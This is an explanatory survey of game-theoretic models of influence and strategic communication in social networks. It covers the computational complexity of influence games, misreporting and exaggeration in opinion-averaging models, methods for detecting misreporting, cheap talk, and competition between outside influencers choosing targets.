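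She therefore speaks in the first round and the adviser speaks in the second, so he attains his goal and she does not. She cannot gain by staying silent, because he would then stay silent too. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. But if she stayed silent in the first round, the adviser would lose his commission by carrying out his threat. He would do better to speak in the second round, and then both would attain their goals.

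Economists usually exclude such equilibria by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. This stricter requirement, called *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, matters equally when players keep a secret agreement because of the threat of later punishment. Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 paper applies this requirement to games of influence.

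Even this test would miss some threats, because agents in these games lose nothing by waiting. If the adviser only needed the manager to think the contract was safe *eventually*, he could keep refusing to speak first for as long as he expected her to speak in the next round. His threat would then pass the test, and the manager would still fail to achieve her goal.

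## How hard it is to compute a strategy or an equilibrium

Three agents with opinions on two issues hold six opinions in total. Each opinion is either true or false and either visible or hidden, so the game has 2¹² = 4,096 states. A memory-less strategy assigns an action to every state, and an agent with two issues has four choices of what to show. Even in this small game, a single agent therefore has 4⁴⁰⁹⁶ memory-less strategies, a number with 2,467 digits. That is too many to search exhaustively, so Grandi and colleagues ask how much time or memory a better method would need.

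### Measuring difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the length, such as its cube. Exponential growth is much faster, because each extra symbol of input can double the time or memory needed.

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time |
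| NP | a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| EXPTIME | solvable in exponential time |
| NEXPTIME | like NP, but the proof and the check may be exponentially long |
| 2EXPTIME | solvable in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially |
| 3EXPTIME | the same with one more exponential |

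Each class includes all those above it. Placing a problem in a class gives only an upper bound on its difficulty, since the problem may be easier. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For strategies and equilibria in games of influence, Grandi and colleagues prove only upper bounds.

### Writing a game as a formula

The paper describes the game in LTL, the language of the goals, so that existing procedures for LTL can answer questions about it. A memory-less strategy becomes a list of if-then statements, one per state, each giving what the agent shows next. The unanimity rule becomes a formula with one part for each of its three cases. For example, agent i will think p is true in the next state if at least one influencer's opinion on p is visible then and all the influencers whose opinions on p are visible then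 think p is true now. The formula combines future visibility with present opinions because agents choose what to show before they update. To find out whether agent i attains its goal γᵢ, a computer checks whether the formulas for the strategies and the update rule together imply γᵢ. Problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete.

The formulas printed in 2016 and 2017 omit the initial state, let an agent without influencers change its opinion at will, and let an agent's visibility change when it skips. As a result, the check can reject a successful strategy. All three gaps are easy to fill. In the 2016 game, the formula need only describe what agent i can see at the start. The implication then holds only if i succeeds from every state it considers possible, as the worst-case definition of a best response requires.

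Grandi and colleagues also state that a majority rule would need exponentially many formulas, one for each group of influencers that could form a majority. That is true if the modeller lists the groups, but a formula of polynomial length can express the rule by counting the votes in binary, so the method also covers majorities.

### Strategies without memory

The easiest problem is checking whether a given set of memory-less strategies, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium. Both papers put this problem in PSPACE. For each agent that does not achieve its goal, the algorithm tries every alternative strategy, reusing the same memory each time.

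This bound is correct but higher than necessary, because the input includes the strategies, and each strategy is a table with a row for every state. In the example with 4,096 states, a computer can follow the history until a state repeats, which takes at most 4,096 rounds, and then test the goals. If the strategies are not an equilibrium, one successful alternative table proves it. The problem is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. The 2016 paper's conjecture that the problem is PSPACE-complete can be true only if coNP equals PSPACE, which few computer scientists expect.

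In 2017, Grandi and colleagues also argue that deciding whether any memory-less equilibrium exists, and whether it is unique, is in PSPACE. Their algorithm goes through all possible sets of strategies, and they argue that each set takes up space polynomial in the size of the input. But the input here is only the game, and the strategy tables are exponentially longer, so the argument establishes only that exponential memory is enough. In the slides for their 2017 talk, they list only the checking problem as being in PSPACE for memory-less strategies.

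A better proof is unlikely to rescue the claim about existence. Suppose a planner has to assign an enormous number of meetings to three days so that no two clashing meetings fall on the same day. A short rule determines which meetings clash. An examiner tests the planner as follows:

1. The examiner names a meeting, using a pattern of visible and hidden opinions as a code.
2. The planner names a day in the same way, while the examiner hides everything.
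3. The examiner names a second meeting, while the planner hides everything.
4. The planner names a day for the second meeting.

The examiner wins if the two meetings clash and the planner gave the same day for both. Otherwise the planner wins. A planner without memory must choose each day from the name of the meeting alone, so it can guarantee a win only if its answers form a valid timetable for all the meetings. The examiner can never guarantee a win, because a planner who knows the examiner's strategy can pick two different days. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when a valid timetable exists.

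The examiner can use 100 issues as a code to name 2¹⁰⁰ meetings, and deciding whether such a timetable exists is NEXPTIME-complete. The PSPACE claim for existence can therefore be true only if PSPACE equals NEXPTIME, which is also thought very unlikely. The problem is hard because the planner has no memory. A planner who remembered the first meeting and its day could choose another day for the second.

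### Strategies with memory

A perfect-recall strategy cannot be written as a table, because it needs an action for each of infinitely many finite histories. For these strategies, Grandi and colleagues use *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which expresses what agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in C have strategies that make φ true whatever the others do. Agent i has a winning strategy exactly when ⟨⟨i⟩⟩γᵢ is true in the initial state.

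Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to its length multiplied by the number of possible transitions between states. The number of transitions is exponential in the numbers of agents and issues, so the 2017 paper concludes that deciding whether an agent has a winning strategy is in EXPTIME.

However, ATL allows only one expression about time directly after each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, and lasting consensus needs two, "eventually always". The richer logic ATL* allows any combination. Inserting a second ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ turns the goal into an ATL formula but changes its meaning. Suppose again that the manager trusts only the adviser, who trusts only a senior partner. The adviser can guarantee lasting agreement with the manager by always speaking. Now suppose the partner disagrees with both of them and has not yet spoken. Whenever the partner first speaks, the adviser will change his mind one round before the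 manager, which briefly breaks their agreement. If the partner never speaks, this remains possible in every round, so the adviser never reaches a state from which he can guarantee unbroken agreement. The ATL version, "he can reach a state from which he can always keep them in agreement", is therefore false, even though he has a winning strategy for the original goal.

Belardinelli and colleagues state that checking formulas of the richer logic, ATL*, is 2EXPTIME-complete in general. This complexity is unavoidable for games of influence with arbitrary LTL goals. Because agents fully control their own visibility, the games can represent the problem of designing a program that meets an LTL specification whatever input it receives. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Since 2EXPTIME is known to be strictly larger than EXPTIME, the 2017 theorem is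 false for LTL goals in general. It holds for lasting consensus and lasting influence, because simple "eventually always" goals like these can be handled by algorithms that run in time polynomial in the number of states and transitions.

The 2017 paper uses *strategy logic* for equilibria, which has variables for strategies. It can express that there are strategies x₁, …, xₙ such that any agent who could attain its goal by switching to some other strategy y already attains it. A *graded* version of the logic can also count, so it can express that there is exactly one equilibrium. Checking these formulas takes doubly exponential time in the size of the structure of states and transitions. Because that structure is exponentially larger than the game, Grandi and colleagues arrive at 3EXPTIME for both existence and uniqueness.

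The corresponding bound for iterated Boolean games is only 2EXPTIME, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists in a game of influence is in 2EXPTIME too. The third exponential comes from applying the general bound to a very large structure. A more direct method looks for a history on which some agents attain their goals and the others can punish any agent who deviates from it. The doubly exponential part of the work then comes from the goals and not from the number of states. Grandi and colleagues think the difference between the bounds arises because strategies in games of influence may have no finite description, whereas those in iterated Boolean games are finite machines. But with LTL goals, any game of influence that has an equilibrium also has one in which every strategy is a finite machine.

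*Games of Influence* gives complexity bounds for both of its models on arbitrary networks. In *Social Choice and Social Networks*, a project summary for the French national research agency (ANR), Grandi calls the model in *Games of Influence* more convincing than the earlier one but "still quite complex" to analyse and compute.

### From shared to exclusive control

Many methods for checking strategies assume that each variable is controlled by one agent, but several influencers may share control of an opinion. Novaro's 2018 slides on the work by Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate shared control with three friends choosing sights to visit. Each can vote for the castle, and they visit it if at least two vote for it.

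The reduction to exclusive control uses the dummy agent and two-step rounds described earlier. It gives each friend a private copy of the variable "castle" and adds a variable, "turn", to mark the step. When "turn" is false, the friends set their copies and the dummy makes "turn" true. When "turn" is true, the friends can do nothing, and the dummy reads their copies and sets the real variable according to the voting rule. Since each round takes two steps, every "next" in a formula becomes two. The new game and formula are only polynomially larger than the old ones.

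The translation changes the truth value of some formulas that place one claim about ability inside another. Suppose there are only two friends, and they visit the castle only if both vote for it, so neither can ever secure the visit alone. In the translated game, once both have voted for it and before the dummy acts, the visit is certain, so it counts as something either friend can bring about. The statement "together they can reach a state from which the first friend alone can secure the visit" is therefore false in the original game but true in the translation. Evaluating such claims only between rounds fixes this. The problem does not affect winning strategies for LTL goals.

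With this reduction, Belardinelli and colleagues show that checking ATL* formulas is PSPACE-complete when agents have memory-less strategies. For games of influence, they claim only that finding a memory-less winning strategy is in PSPACE relative to the size of the structure, which they note is exponentially larger than the game.

### What incomplete information adds

In the 2016 game, strategies are uniform and memory-less, so there are finitely many of them and a computer could in principle try them all. The faulty rule about knowledge does not affect this. If agents remember the past but see only part of the present, the question of whether a group of them can guarantee a goal is *undecidable* in general, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

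No algorithm can always determine whether even two partners can succeed against an opponent if they receive separate private messages. The opponent can question each partner about different steps of a computation, and the two can be sure of answering consistently only by following the computation correctly. Such an algorithm would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

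Several restrictions make the problem decidable again. One is to limit the agents' memory to a fixed size, another is to consider only what a single agent can guarantee, and a third is to require that the members of the group can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. A fourth is to make all actions public. Francesco Belardinelli, Alessio Lomuscio, Aniello Murano and Sasha Rubin proved in 2017 that the problem is then 2EXPTIME-complete.

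Games of influence satisfy this last condition. Hidden opinions are private, but everyone can see which agents are showing their opinion on each issue. The update rule is deterministic, so the initial opinions and the public record of who showed what determine all later opinions. An agent can therefore be uncertain only about the other agents' initial opinions. With three agents and two issues, there are at most 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, and this number can't grow during the game. Giving the agents perfect recall would therefore not make the 2016 game undecidable. This guarantee would be lost if the adviser could show his opinion to the manager alone, because agents could then receive private messages.

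### Worst cases and actual agents

These classes describe how hard the hardest games of each size become as the size grows without limit, and many games are far easier. The example with 4,096 states has 4,096 × 4³ = 262,144 transitions, so a computer can quickly work out whether an agent with perfect recall can guarantee lasting consensus. If the goal concerns only one issue, the computer can ignore the others. A game with ten agents then has about a million states and a billion transitions, which is still manageable. With thirty agents, it has more than 10¹⁸ states, and a direct search is infeasible.

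Some agents don't need to search for a strategy, because always speaking guarantees them lasting agreement with their followers, even in a network of thousands. Worst-case hardness also doesn't protect anyone from manipulation, since a particular case can be easy. In the original contract example, the adviser only has to keep quiet at the right moment.

Hardness is a more serious problem when equilibrium is used as a prediction. If finding an equilibrium takes doubly exponential time, we have little reason to expect agents to calculate one, although they might still reach one by habit or trial and error. Researchers on related models often use approximate methods. Irfan and Ortiz combine their complexity results with heuristics, which are faster but have no guarantee. xLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, studies competition between outside persuaders. It reports that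 the problem is harder than it looks even with simple opinion dynamics, but that tractable approximations capture its essential structure. Belardinelli and colleagues instead see a reason to have computers check particular games, since general descriptions of the equilibria seem hard to prove.

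## When agents can lie or exaggerate

In a game of influence, an agent who thinks p is false can never say that p is true, even to a listener who trusts nobody else. Other models, most of which use numerical opinions, allow *misreporting*, where agents state an opinion they don't hold or exaggerate one they do.

### Feeding a false opinion into the average

Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, start from the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which each agent mixes its neighbours' opinions with a fixed inner opinion. They let some agents, whom they call strategic, replace their true inner opinion sᵢ with a false one before the process begins. After that, everybody follows the rule as if the false opinions were real. Each strategic agent picks the false opinion that minimises its cost once opinions have settled at z₁, …, zₙ:

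cᵢ = (1 − α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² + α (zᵢ − sᵢ)²

The agent wants to end up close to both its neighbours and its own *true* opinion, so ideally the neighbours move towards that opinion. Jalan and Papachristou call α the susceptibility to persuasion, although a higher α makes an agent hold on to its inner opinion more firmly.

Suppose the accountant and the lawyer listen to each other with weight 1, and α is ½ for both. His true opinion is 0 and hers is 1, where 1 means the contract is safe.

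| Who lies | Inner opinions they report | Where they settle | His cost | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 and 1 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only the accountant | −0.2 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| Both | −0.25 and 1.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

The accountant's exaggeration pulls both settled opinions towards 0. His own moves closer to what he really thinks, but the gap between him and the lawyer widens. At −0.2 the two effects balance, so he has no reason to exaggerate further.

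When both lie, they pull in opposite directions, and each has a higher cost than if neither had lied. But if the accountant alone went back to reporting 0, his cost would rise from 0.156 to 0.174. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did.

Jalan and Papachristou define the *price of misreporting* as the total cost to all agents when the strategic ones lie, divided by the total when everyone is honest. For this pair it is 0.3125/0.2222, or about 1.41.

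The price can be far higher, because agents may report any number as their inner opinion. The formula includes only the settled opinions, so a false report is not penalized in itself. If α were 0.01, the accountant and the lawyer would give almost no weight to their inner opinions. They would report −32.9 and 33.9, and the price would be about 45.

### Simulated lies on real networks

Jalan and Papachristou computed such equilibria on three real networks: 548 Twitter users who debated the 2013 Delhi elections, 556 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 1,490 liberal and conservative blogs. The Twitter and Reddit users' opinions come from sentiment analysis of their posts, and each blog's opinion comes from its political camp. The lies are simulated, so the results show what strategic users could do under the model, not what these users did.

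With α at ½, making only the most central 1% of agents strategic (six users on Twitter or Reddit, 15 blogs) can affect the outcome by "several orders of magnitude", according to the paper. The outcome is measured by the price of misreporting, the spread of settled opinions around their average, and the squared differences between neighbours.

In another experiment, the most central half of the agents were strategic. Their settled opinions on Reddit still followed the ones they would have reached honestly, with an R² of 0.94 at α = ½ and 0.78 at α = ¼ (1 would be a perfect linear fit). On the blog network the figures were 0.74 and 0.18, and on Twitter they were below 0.25 for both values of α. Adding liars did not always increase disagreement, since opposing lies can offset each other.

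The very large effects depend partly on how the model treats well-connected people. Setting α = ½ gives equal weight to an agent's own opinion and those of others only if the agent's links have a total weight of 1, though the paper describes it simply as an equal balance. The average Reddit user in the data has about 32 links. If each has weight 1, the user's inner opinion counts for only one part in 33, and the user benefits from enormous lies just as the pair with a low α did. Users who had to stay within a recognisable range of opinions could do less damage.

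Jalan and Papachristou also give an upper bound on the price of misreporting when everyone is strategic and has the same α. With a = α/(1 − α), it is

price ≤ (λ + 4a)(λ + a)² / a⁵

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which is at most twice the largest total weight of any agent's links. For the accountant and the lawyer λ is 2 and a is 1, so the bound is 54, far above the true 1.41.

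However, the bound is false in general. With α = 0.9, the pair's price should be below 0.08, but it is actually 1.02. The proof uses an incorrect formula for the equilibrium. At α = ½, the formula gives 0 and 0.667 for the pair, but the correct values are 0.25 and 0.75. The paper's conclusion that lies do little harm when nobody has many links may still be right, but it needs another proof.

### When each lie has a cost

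Lying usually costs something, such as effort or reputation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add this cost to DeGroot averaging. In the simplest version of their model, agent i has a true opinion θᵢ and reports xᵢ. The group's consensus y is an average of the reports, weighted by each agent's long-run influence πᵢ. Each agent minimises

½ (y − θᵢ)² + ½ cᵢ (xᵢ − θᵢ)²

so it wants the consensus near its own opinion but pays for the size of its lie. There is exactly one equilibrium, and in it agent i reports

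xᵢ = y + (1 + πᵢ/cᵢ)(θᵢ − y)

Everyone whose opinion differs from the consensus exaggerates that difference, and those with more influence or a smaller penalty for lying exaggerate more. Anyone who measures polarisation from the opinions people report will therefore overestimate it.

If the accountant and the lawyer have equal influence and c = 1, the accountant reports −0.25 and the lawyer reports 1.25. Their lies cancel out, so the consensus is 0.5, the same as if they had been honest. If lying becomes easier for the lawyer and her c falls to 0.25, she reports 1.67, he reports −0.33, and the consensus moves to 0.67. Easier lying distorts the consensus only if the people who can lie easily, or who have the most influence, lean to one side.

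A platform that combines several channels, such as a forum and a review site, can make lying less effective because an agent has to lie in each channel separately and bears a cost each time. The effect of an agent's lying depends on the square of its influence in each channel divided by its cost of lying there, summed over the channels. If the costs are the same everywhere and each agent's influence is spread evenly over L channels, this sum is L times smaller than with a single channel. The protection can fail when the platform gives a lot of weight to a channel where agents with extreme opinions have a low cost of lying.

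With a quadratic cost, the first small exaggeration is almost free, which is why nearly everyone lies a little. Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Says What*, instead charge the speaker a fixed amount γ for each unit of misreporting. In their model, people exchange reports and then choose actions, and each wants to act in line with their neighbours. A speaker who faces a listener who believes reports is honest if the difference between the speaker's own action and the listener's expected action is at most

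γ / (2σw)

Here σ is how much the speaker cares about acting alike, and w is how far the listener's action moves per unit of the report. With a penalty of γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and w = ½, the speaker tolerates a difference of up to 0.2 before lying. If the listener responds twice as strongly, the limit falls to 0.1. So a penalty that keeps the speaker honest with a listener who barely responds may be too small when the listener responds strongly.

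### Finding out who lied

A platform that knows the network and α can run the Friedkin–Johnsen rule backwards. From the settled opinions 0.25 and 0.75, it can work out that the accountant reported −0.25 and the lawyer reported 1.25. It can't work out what they really think this way, so it needs some other way to tell that the reports are false.

To detect whether anyone has lied, Jalan and Papachristou use a standard t-test to compare the average of the recovered inner opinions with a historical average. In their simulations on Twitter and Reddit data, the test made no errors at the 5% significance level. But they gave it the exact network and the exact average of the true opinions, so an honest group would match the historical average perfectly and a false alarm was impossible. The test can also miss liars who pull in opposite directions, since opinions of −0.25 and 1.25, for example, have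 the same average as the true opinions, 0.5.

Their method for identifying the liars assumes that true opinions follow from known features of each person, such as where they live or their position in the network. It has these steps:

1. Recover the reported inner opinions.
2. Fit a rule that predicts opinions from the features, using a form of regression that sets aside the people who fit worst.
3. Rank people by the gap between their reported and predicted opinions.
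4. Flag the k people with the largest gaps, where k is the number of liars, which the platform must already know.

The method identified randomly chosen liars with high accuracy when they made up 5% to 20% of a network. But one version of the blog test used political camp as the feature. The researchers had also used camp to assign the true opinions, so the method's main assumption was bound to hold. On a real platform, someone with an honest but unusual opinion would look like a liar.

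Jalan and Papachristou also state that, in a network with two camps, the method is guaranteed to find every liar if there are fewer than n/17 of them, where n is the size of the larger camp. That can't be right when the other camp is tiny. If its only member lies, the regression fits the lie perfectly because there is nobody else in the camp for comparison. The limit has to depend on the size of the smaller camp.

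In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a strategic person says different things in different channels. This discrepancy may be a clue to lying, and finding it doesn't require predicting anyone's true opinion. In their numerical example, an agent whose true opinion is 1.5 reports 2.49 in one channel and 2.77 in another. The discrepancy is larger for people further from the consensus. It disappears if a person's influence, relative to the penalty for lying, is the same in both channels, though that person may still be lying in both.

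### Cheap talk

The listeners so far believe what they hear, or at least never consider the speaker's motives. But a manager who knows about the adviser's commission would discount his praise of the contract. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a speaker can still convey to such a listener. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the speaker faces no direct penalty for what he says and the listener cannot check it.

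Suppose the safety of the contract is a number t, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and known only to the adviser. The manager wants her estimate to equal t, but the adviser wants it to equal t + 0.05. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 0.05 to each. If she then subtracted 0.05, he would add 0.10, so no exact figure is credible, however she corrects it.

He can still tell her credibly which of a few ranges t is in:

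| What he says | True value of t | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If t is exactly 0.467, he would like her estimate to be 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733, so he is indifferent between saying "medium" and "high". If t is slightly lower he prefers "medium", and if it is slightly higher he prefers "high", so he has no reason to misstate the range. The ranges get wider towards the top because he is tempted to overstate, and the vagueness of "high" makes it less useful for overstating.

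With a bias of 0.05, he can use at most three ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more he can convey nothing. There is always an equilibrium in which she ignores him and he talks at random. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model divides the possible values into ranges like these. They also showed, under further assumptions, that communication can be more informative when the two people's preferences are closer. In a corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel's paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

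*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies the case between lying freely and being unable to lie. The speaker wants to seem better than he is, and faces a penalty that grows with the size of his lie. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every speaker exaggerates, but the listener expects this and isn't systematically deceived. Speakers bear the penalty and gain nothing on average, but a speaker who reported honestly would be underestimated, because the listener would discount his report too. At the top of the scale there is no room left to exaggerate, so the best speakers all make the highest claims and the listener can't tell them apart. As the penalty for lying grows, reports get closer to the truth. Games of influence correspond to the extreme case where an agent cannot lie and his only alternative to telling the truth is to stay silent.

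### How the network creates exaggeration

Crawford and Sobel simply assume that the adviser's preferences differ from the manager's. Munif and colleagues derive the difference from the network. Opinions in their model range from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. Each speaker sends one public message and wants every listener's next opinion to be as close as possible to the speaker's own. Listener k keeps a weight αₖ, called inertia, on its current opinion and divides the rest among its influencers. Speaker i's message therefore enters k's next opinion with the weight

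vₖ = (1 − αₖ) wₖᵢ

where wₖᵢ is i's share of the attention that k gives to others.

Suppose the speaker's opinion is x and the listeners take from the message an estimate y of that opinion. Everything else that affects a listener averages out to zero, because opinions are independent at the start and equally likely to lean either way. Listener k's expected next opinion is then vₖy. The speaker wants this to be close to x for all listeners at once, and so minimises Σₖ (vₖy − x)². The best y is ξx, where

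ξ = Σₖ vₖ / Σₖ vₖ²

Munif and colleagues call ξ the *exaggeration factor*. For one listener who has inertia ½ and listens only to the speaker, v is ½ and ξ = ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. A speaker whose opinion is 0.3 wants this listener to think it is 0.6, because the listener will move only halfway from neutral to the speaker's apparent opinion. If there are two listeners with inertia ½ who each give the speaker half of their attention, v is ¼ for both and ξ = ½ ÷ ⅛ = 4.

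The factor doubled because each listener gives the speaker less attention, not because there are more listeners. With a thousand listeners of the second kind, it would still be 4. In this model, people exaggerate more when their audience is harder to influence. How strongly a speaker wants to persuade makes no difference, as long as they want to at all, because the model has no penalty for lying.

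If the listeners are naive, a speaker with opinion x states ξx, cut off at −1 or 1. With ξ = 4, every speaker whose opinion is above 0.25 claims an opinion of 1.

If listeners reason about motives, no speaker with ξ above 1 can credibly reveal an exact opinion. Suppose listeners could infer every opinion exactly from the messages. With ξ = 2, a speaker whose opinion is 0.2 wants them to believe it is 0.4, and can achieve this by sending the message a speaker at 0.4 would send. The same problem arises with any code that reveals every opinion, including one in which all speakers double their figures and all listeners halve them. Messages can therefore convey only the range in which an opinion lies, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

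If all opinions from −1 to 1 are equally likely, the boundaries τ₁, τ₂ and so on between the ranges satisfy

τₗ₊₁ − (4ξ − 2)τₗ + τₗ₋₁ = 0

With three messages and ξ = 2, speakers whose opinions lie between −0.143 and 0.143 call themselves neutral. Those above that range say "yes" and those below it say "no". Listeners take "yes" to mean 0.571, the average opinion of the speakers who say it.

A constant bias like the adviser's limits how many messages can be credible. Here any number is possible, because a speaker whose opinion is exactly 0 has no wish to exaggerate. But the extra messages add little, because they only distinguish between opinions close to 0.

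| Exaggeration factor | Neutral range with three messages | Largest range not covered by the two extreme messages, however many there are | Speakers who send an extreme message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.143 to 0.143 | −0.172 to 0.172 | at least 83% |
| 4 | −0.067 to 0.067 | −0.072 to 0.072 | at least 93% |
| 10 | −0.026 to 0.026 | −0.026 to 0.026 | at least 97% |

When ξ is large, almost everybody sends one of two messages, so public discussion is close to a series of yes-or-no statements even though private opinions can fall anywhere in between. This gives some support to treating public opinions as two-valued, as games of influence do, although private opinions in those games are two-valued as well.

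Exaggeration can arise even when people want the same thing. Bhowmik and colleagues compare a network in which all three people hear one another's reports with a star, in which two outer people communicate only with the one in the centre. Each person has one piece of information about a shared problem and wants to take an action that fits the total and also matches their neighbours' actions. If everyone hears everything and preferences are identical, people can report as precisely as they like.

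In the star, when an outer person's report raises the centre's estimate of their information by one unit, the centre's action rises by only 3/5, because the centre also wants to match the other outer person, who has not heard the report. The outer person would need to overstate by a factor of 5/3 to move the centre far enough. The equation for the boundaries has the same form as the one derived by Munif and colleagues, with ξ = 5/3, so the outer person can convey only ranges here too. There is no conflict of interest to remove, so the remedy here is to make the reports public.

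### Signalling rules fixed once

Munif and colleagues also let opinions change over many rounds. They ran their model on a well-known network of 34 members of a university karate club that split into two factions. With honest messages, the members reached a moderate consensus. With exaggeration and naive listeners, they all ended up at an extreme. With five messages and listeners who allowed for exaggeration, opinions settled into separate clusters, none at an extreme. On a network of five people with very low inertia, two kept switching between neighbouring messages and opinions never settled. These are single runs, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

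In all of these runs, the speakers and listeners work out their signalling rules once, before the first round, and never change them. Munif and colleagues acknowledge that fully rational agents would work them out again every round. But opinions that start out independent become linked as soon as people influence one another, and tracking all the links would make the problem very hard. The researchers justify this shortcut by suggesting that conventions about what words mean change much more slowly than opinions do.

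A fixed rule can cause problems even between two people. Suppose the accountant and the lawyer listen only to each other, both have inertia ½, and they use the three messages for ξ = 2. His opinion is −0.8 and hers is 0.95, so he says "no" and she says "yes". She takes his "no" to mean −0.571, and her opinion falls to 0.189, which is still above 0.143, so she says "yes" again in the next round.

The accountant could work out that her opinion is now at most 0.214, because even someone who started at 1 would have dropped to 0.214 after hearing him. But under the fixed rule he again takes her "yes" to mean 0.571.

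## Outside influencers and changing ties

The adviser belongs to the network he tries to influence, so other members can change his opinion while he tries to change theirs. Agent 2 in the row of four went wrong this way, spreading an opinion it was about to abandon. An outsider, such as a lobbyist or an advertiser, avoids this problem because his opinion is fixed. He buys the attention of members he selects. A designer, such as a vendor who decides which test results to publish, instead controls what information the members receive.

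### Two outsiders with one target each

Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic Influence in Social Networks*, study two outsiders with opposite opinions, 1 and 0. Each attaches himself to one member of a network that follows DeGroot averaging, and wants the members' average long-run opinion to be as close as possible to his own. If the first outsider has influence μ, his target gives him μ times the weight of an ordinary neighbour. The second outsider has influence λ. A member i with dᵢ neighbours, targeted by both, therefore updates as follows:

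xᵢ(t+1) = (sum of the neighbours' opinions + μ × 1 + λ × 0) / (dᵢ + μ + λ)

The members' starting opinions have no effect in the long run, because only the outsiders never change their opinions. A single outsider would eventually convert everybody, no matter which member he targeted.

Suppose a seller wants the contract signed and a rival supplier does not. The adviser and the accountant listen only to the manager, who gives them equal weight. The table shows the long-run average opinion, which the seller wants to raise and the rival wants to lower.

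| Seller's target | Rival's target | Equal influence (1 and 1) | Stronger rival (1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager | manager | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| adviser | manager | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| manager | adviser | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| adviser | adviser | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| adviser | accountant | 0.50 | 0.40 |

When the two outsiders have equal influence, both target the manager and neither gains by switching. If the rival is stronger, the seller does better by switching to the adviser. The rival then follows him to the adviser, the seller returns to the manager, and the rival follows him again. No pair of fixed targets is an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which the rival always targets the manager and the seller chooses the adviser or the accountant with equal probability.

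Grabisch and colleagues characterise good targets by two properties. A member's *intermediacy* measures how much of the network their influence reaches before another possible target's does. *Influenceability* measures how easily an outsider can sway the member, and it tends to be higher for members with few neighbours.

The two combine into a simple rule if listening is mutual and members weight their neighbours equally. A walk starts at a random member and keeps moving to a random neighbour until it reaches i or j, and p is the probability that it reaches j first. If both outsiders are at i, one of them gains by moving to j exactly when p is greater than his share of their combined influence. In the example, p is ⅓ for a move from the manager to the adviser, because only a walk that starts at the adviser reaches him first. An outsider with half the combined influence should therefore stay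 with the manager, and one with a quarter should move to the adviser.

With equal influence, networks of this kind always have an equilibrium in fixed targets. Opinions settle like voltages in a circuit whose links are identical resistors, and the best target is the member with the least total resistance to the others. With unequal influence, whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the network. If four people are linked only to a fifth in the centre, p is ⅕ for each of the four. Even an outsider with a quarter of the influence then stays at the centre, so the game has an equilibrium in fixed targets. *Strategic Influence in Social Networks* states in its abstract that games with uneven influence have only mixed equilibria, which is not true of every network.

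### How people choose targets

Comola, Rusinowska and Villeval (2024), in *Competing for Influence in Networks through Strategic Targeting*, tested this game on 423 participants in Lyon, most of them students. Each participant had an influence of 1 and faced a computerised opponent whose influence ranged from 1 to 5. The five members of the network were also automated, and their links formed a line, a kite, a star or a butterfly (two triangles that share a corner). Because participants saw the opponent's target before choosing their own, the experiment tests whether people find a best response, not whether two people would reach an equilibrium.

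Each participant made 40 choices and earned up to 600 units for each, in proportion to how close they came to the best attainable average. In the main treatment, they chose a best response 70% of the time. But someone who always targeted the centre would also have been right in 28 of the 40 situations, or 70%, so this figure alone is weak evidence of strategic thinking.

When the opponent targeted the periphery, the centre was always a best response, and participants chose correctly 76% of the time. When the opponent targeted the centre, the centre was a best response in only 8 of 20 situations, but participants chose correctly 65% of the time. They did adapt to the opponent's target, though they also made mistakes when the simplest choice was correct.

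The participants had some consistent biases. In a statistical model that included both factors, being at the centre of the network multiplied a member's odds of being chosen by about 3.3, and being a best response multiplied them by about 3.2. Participants tended to avoid the opponent's target, and being that target lowered a member's odds by a quarter. They also favoured members who already leaned their way, although starting opinions make no difference to the result. Moving the central member away from the middle of the screen hardly changed how often participants were right.

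These mistakes moderately reduced participants' earnings. Those who wrongly targeted the centre earned 520 units on average, and those who wrongly chose a peripheral member the opponent had not targeted earned 540.

### Moving targets and more players

A real campaign can change its target. *Dynamic competition over social networks* (Mandel and Venel, 2020) lets both outsiders choose a new target in every round, and each cares about the average opinion over the whole game. If every member's opinion eventually depends at least slightly on every other member's, the game has a long-run value, which each patient outsider can guarantee without knowing exactly how long the game will last. This value doesn't depend on the starting opinions or on what the outsiders see of each other's choices.

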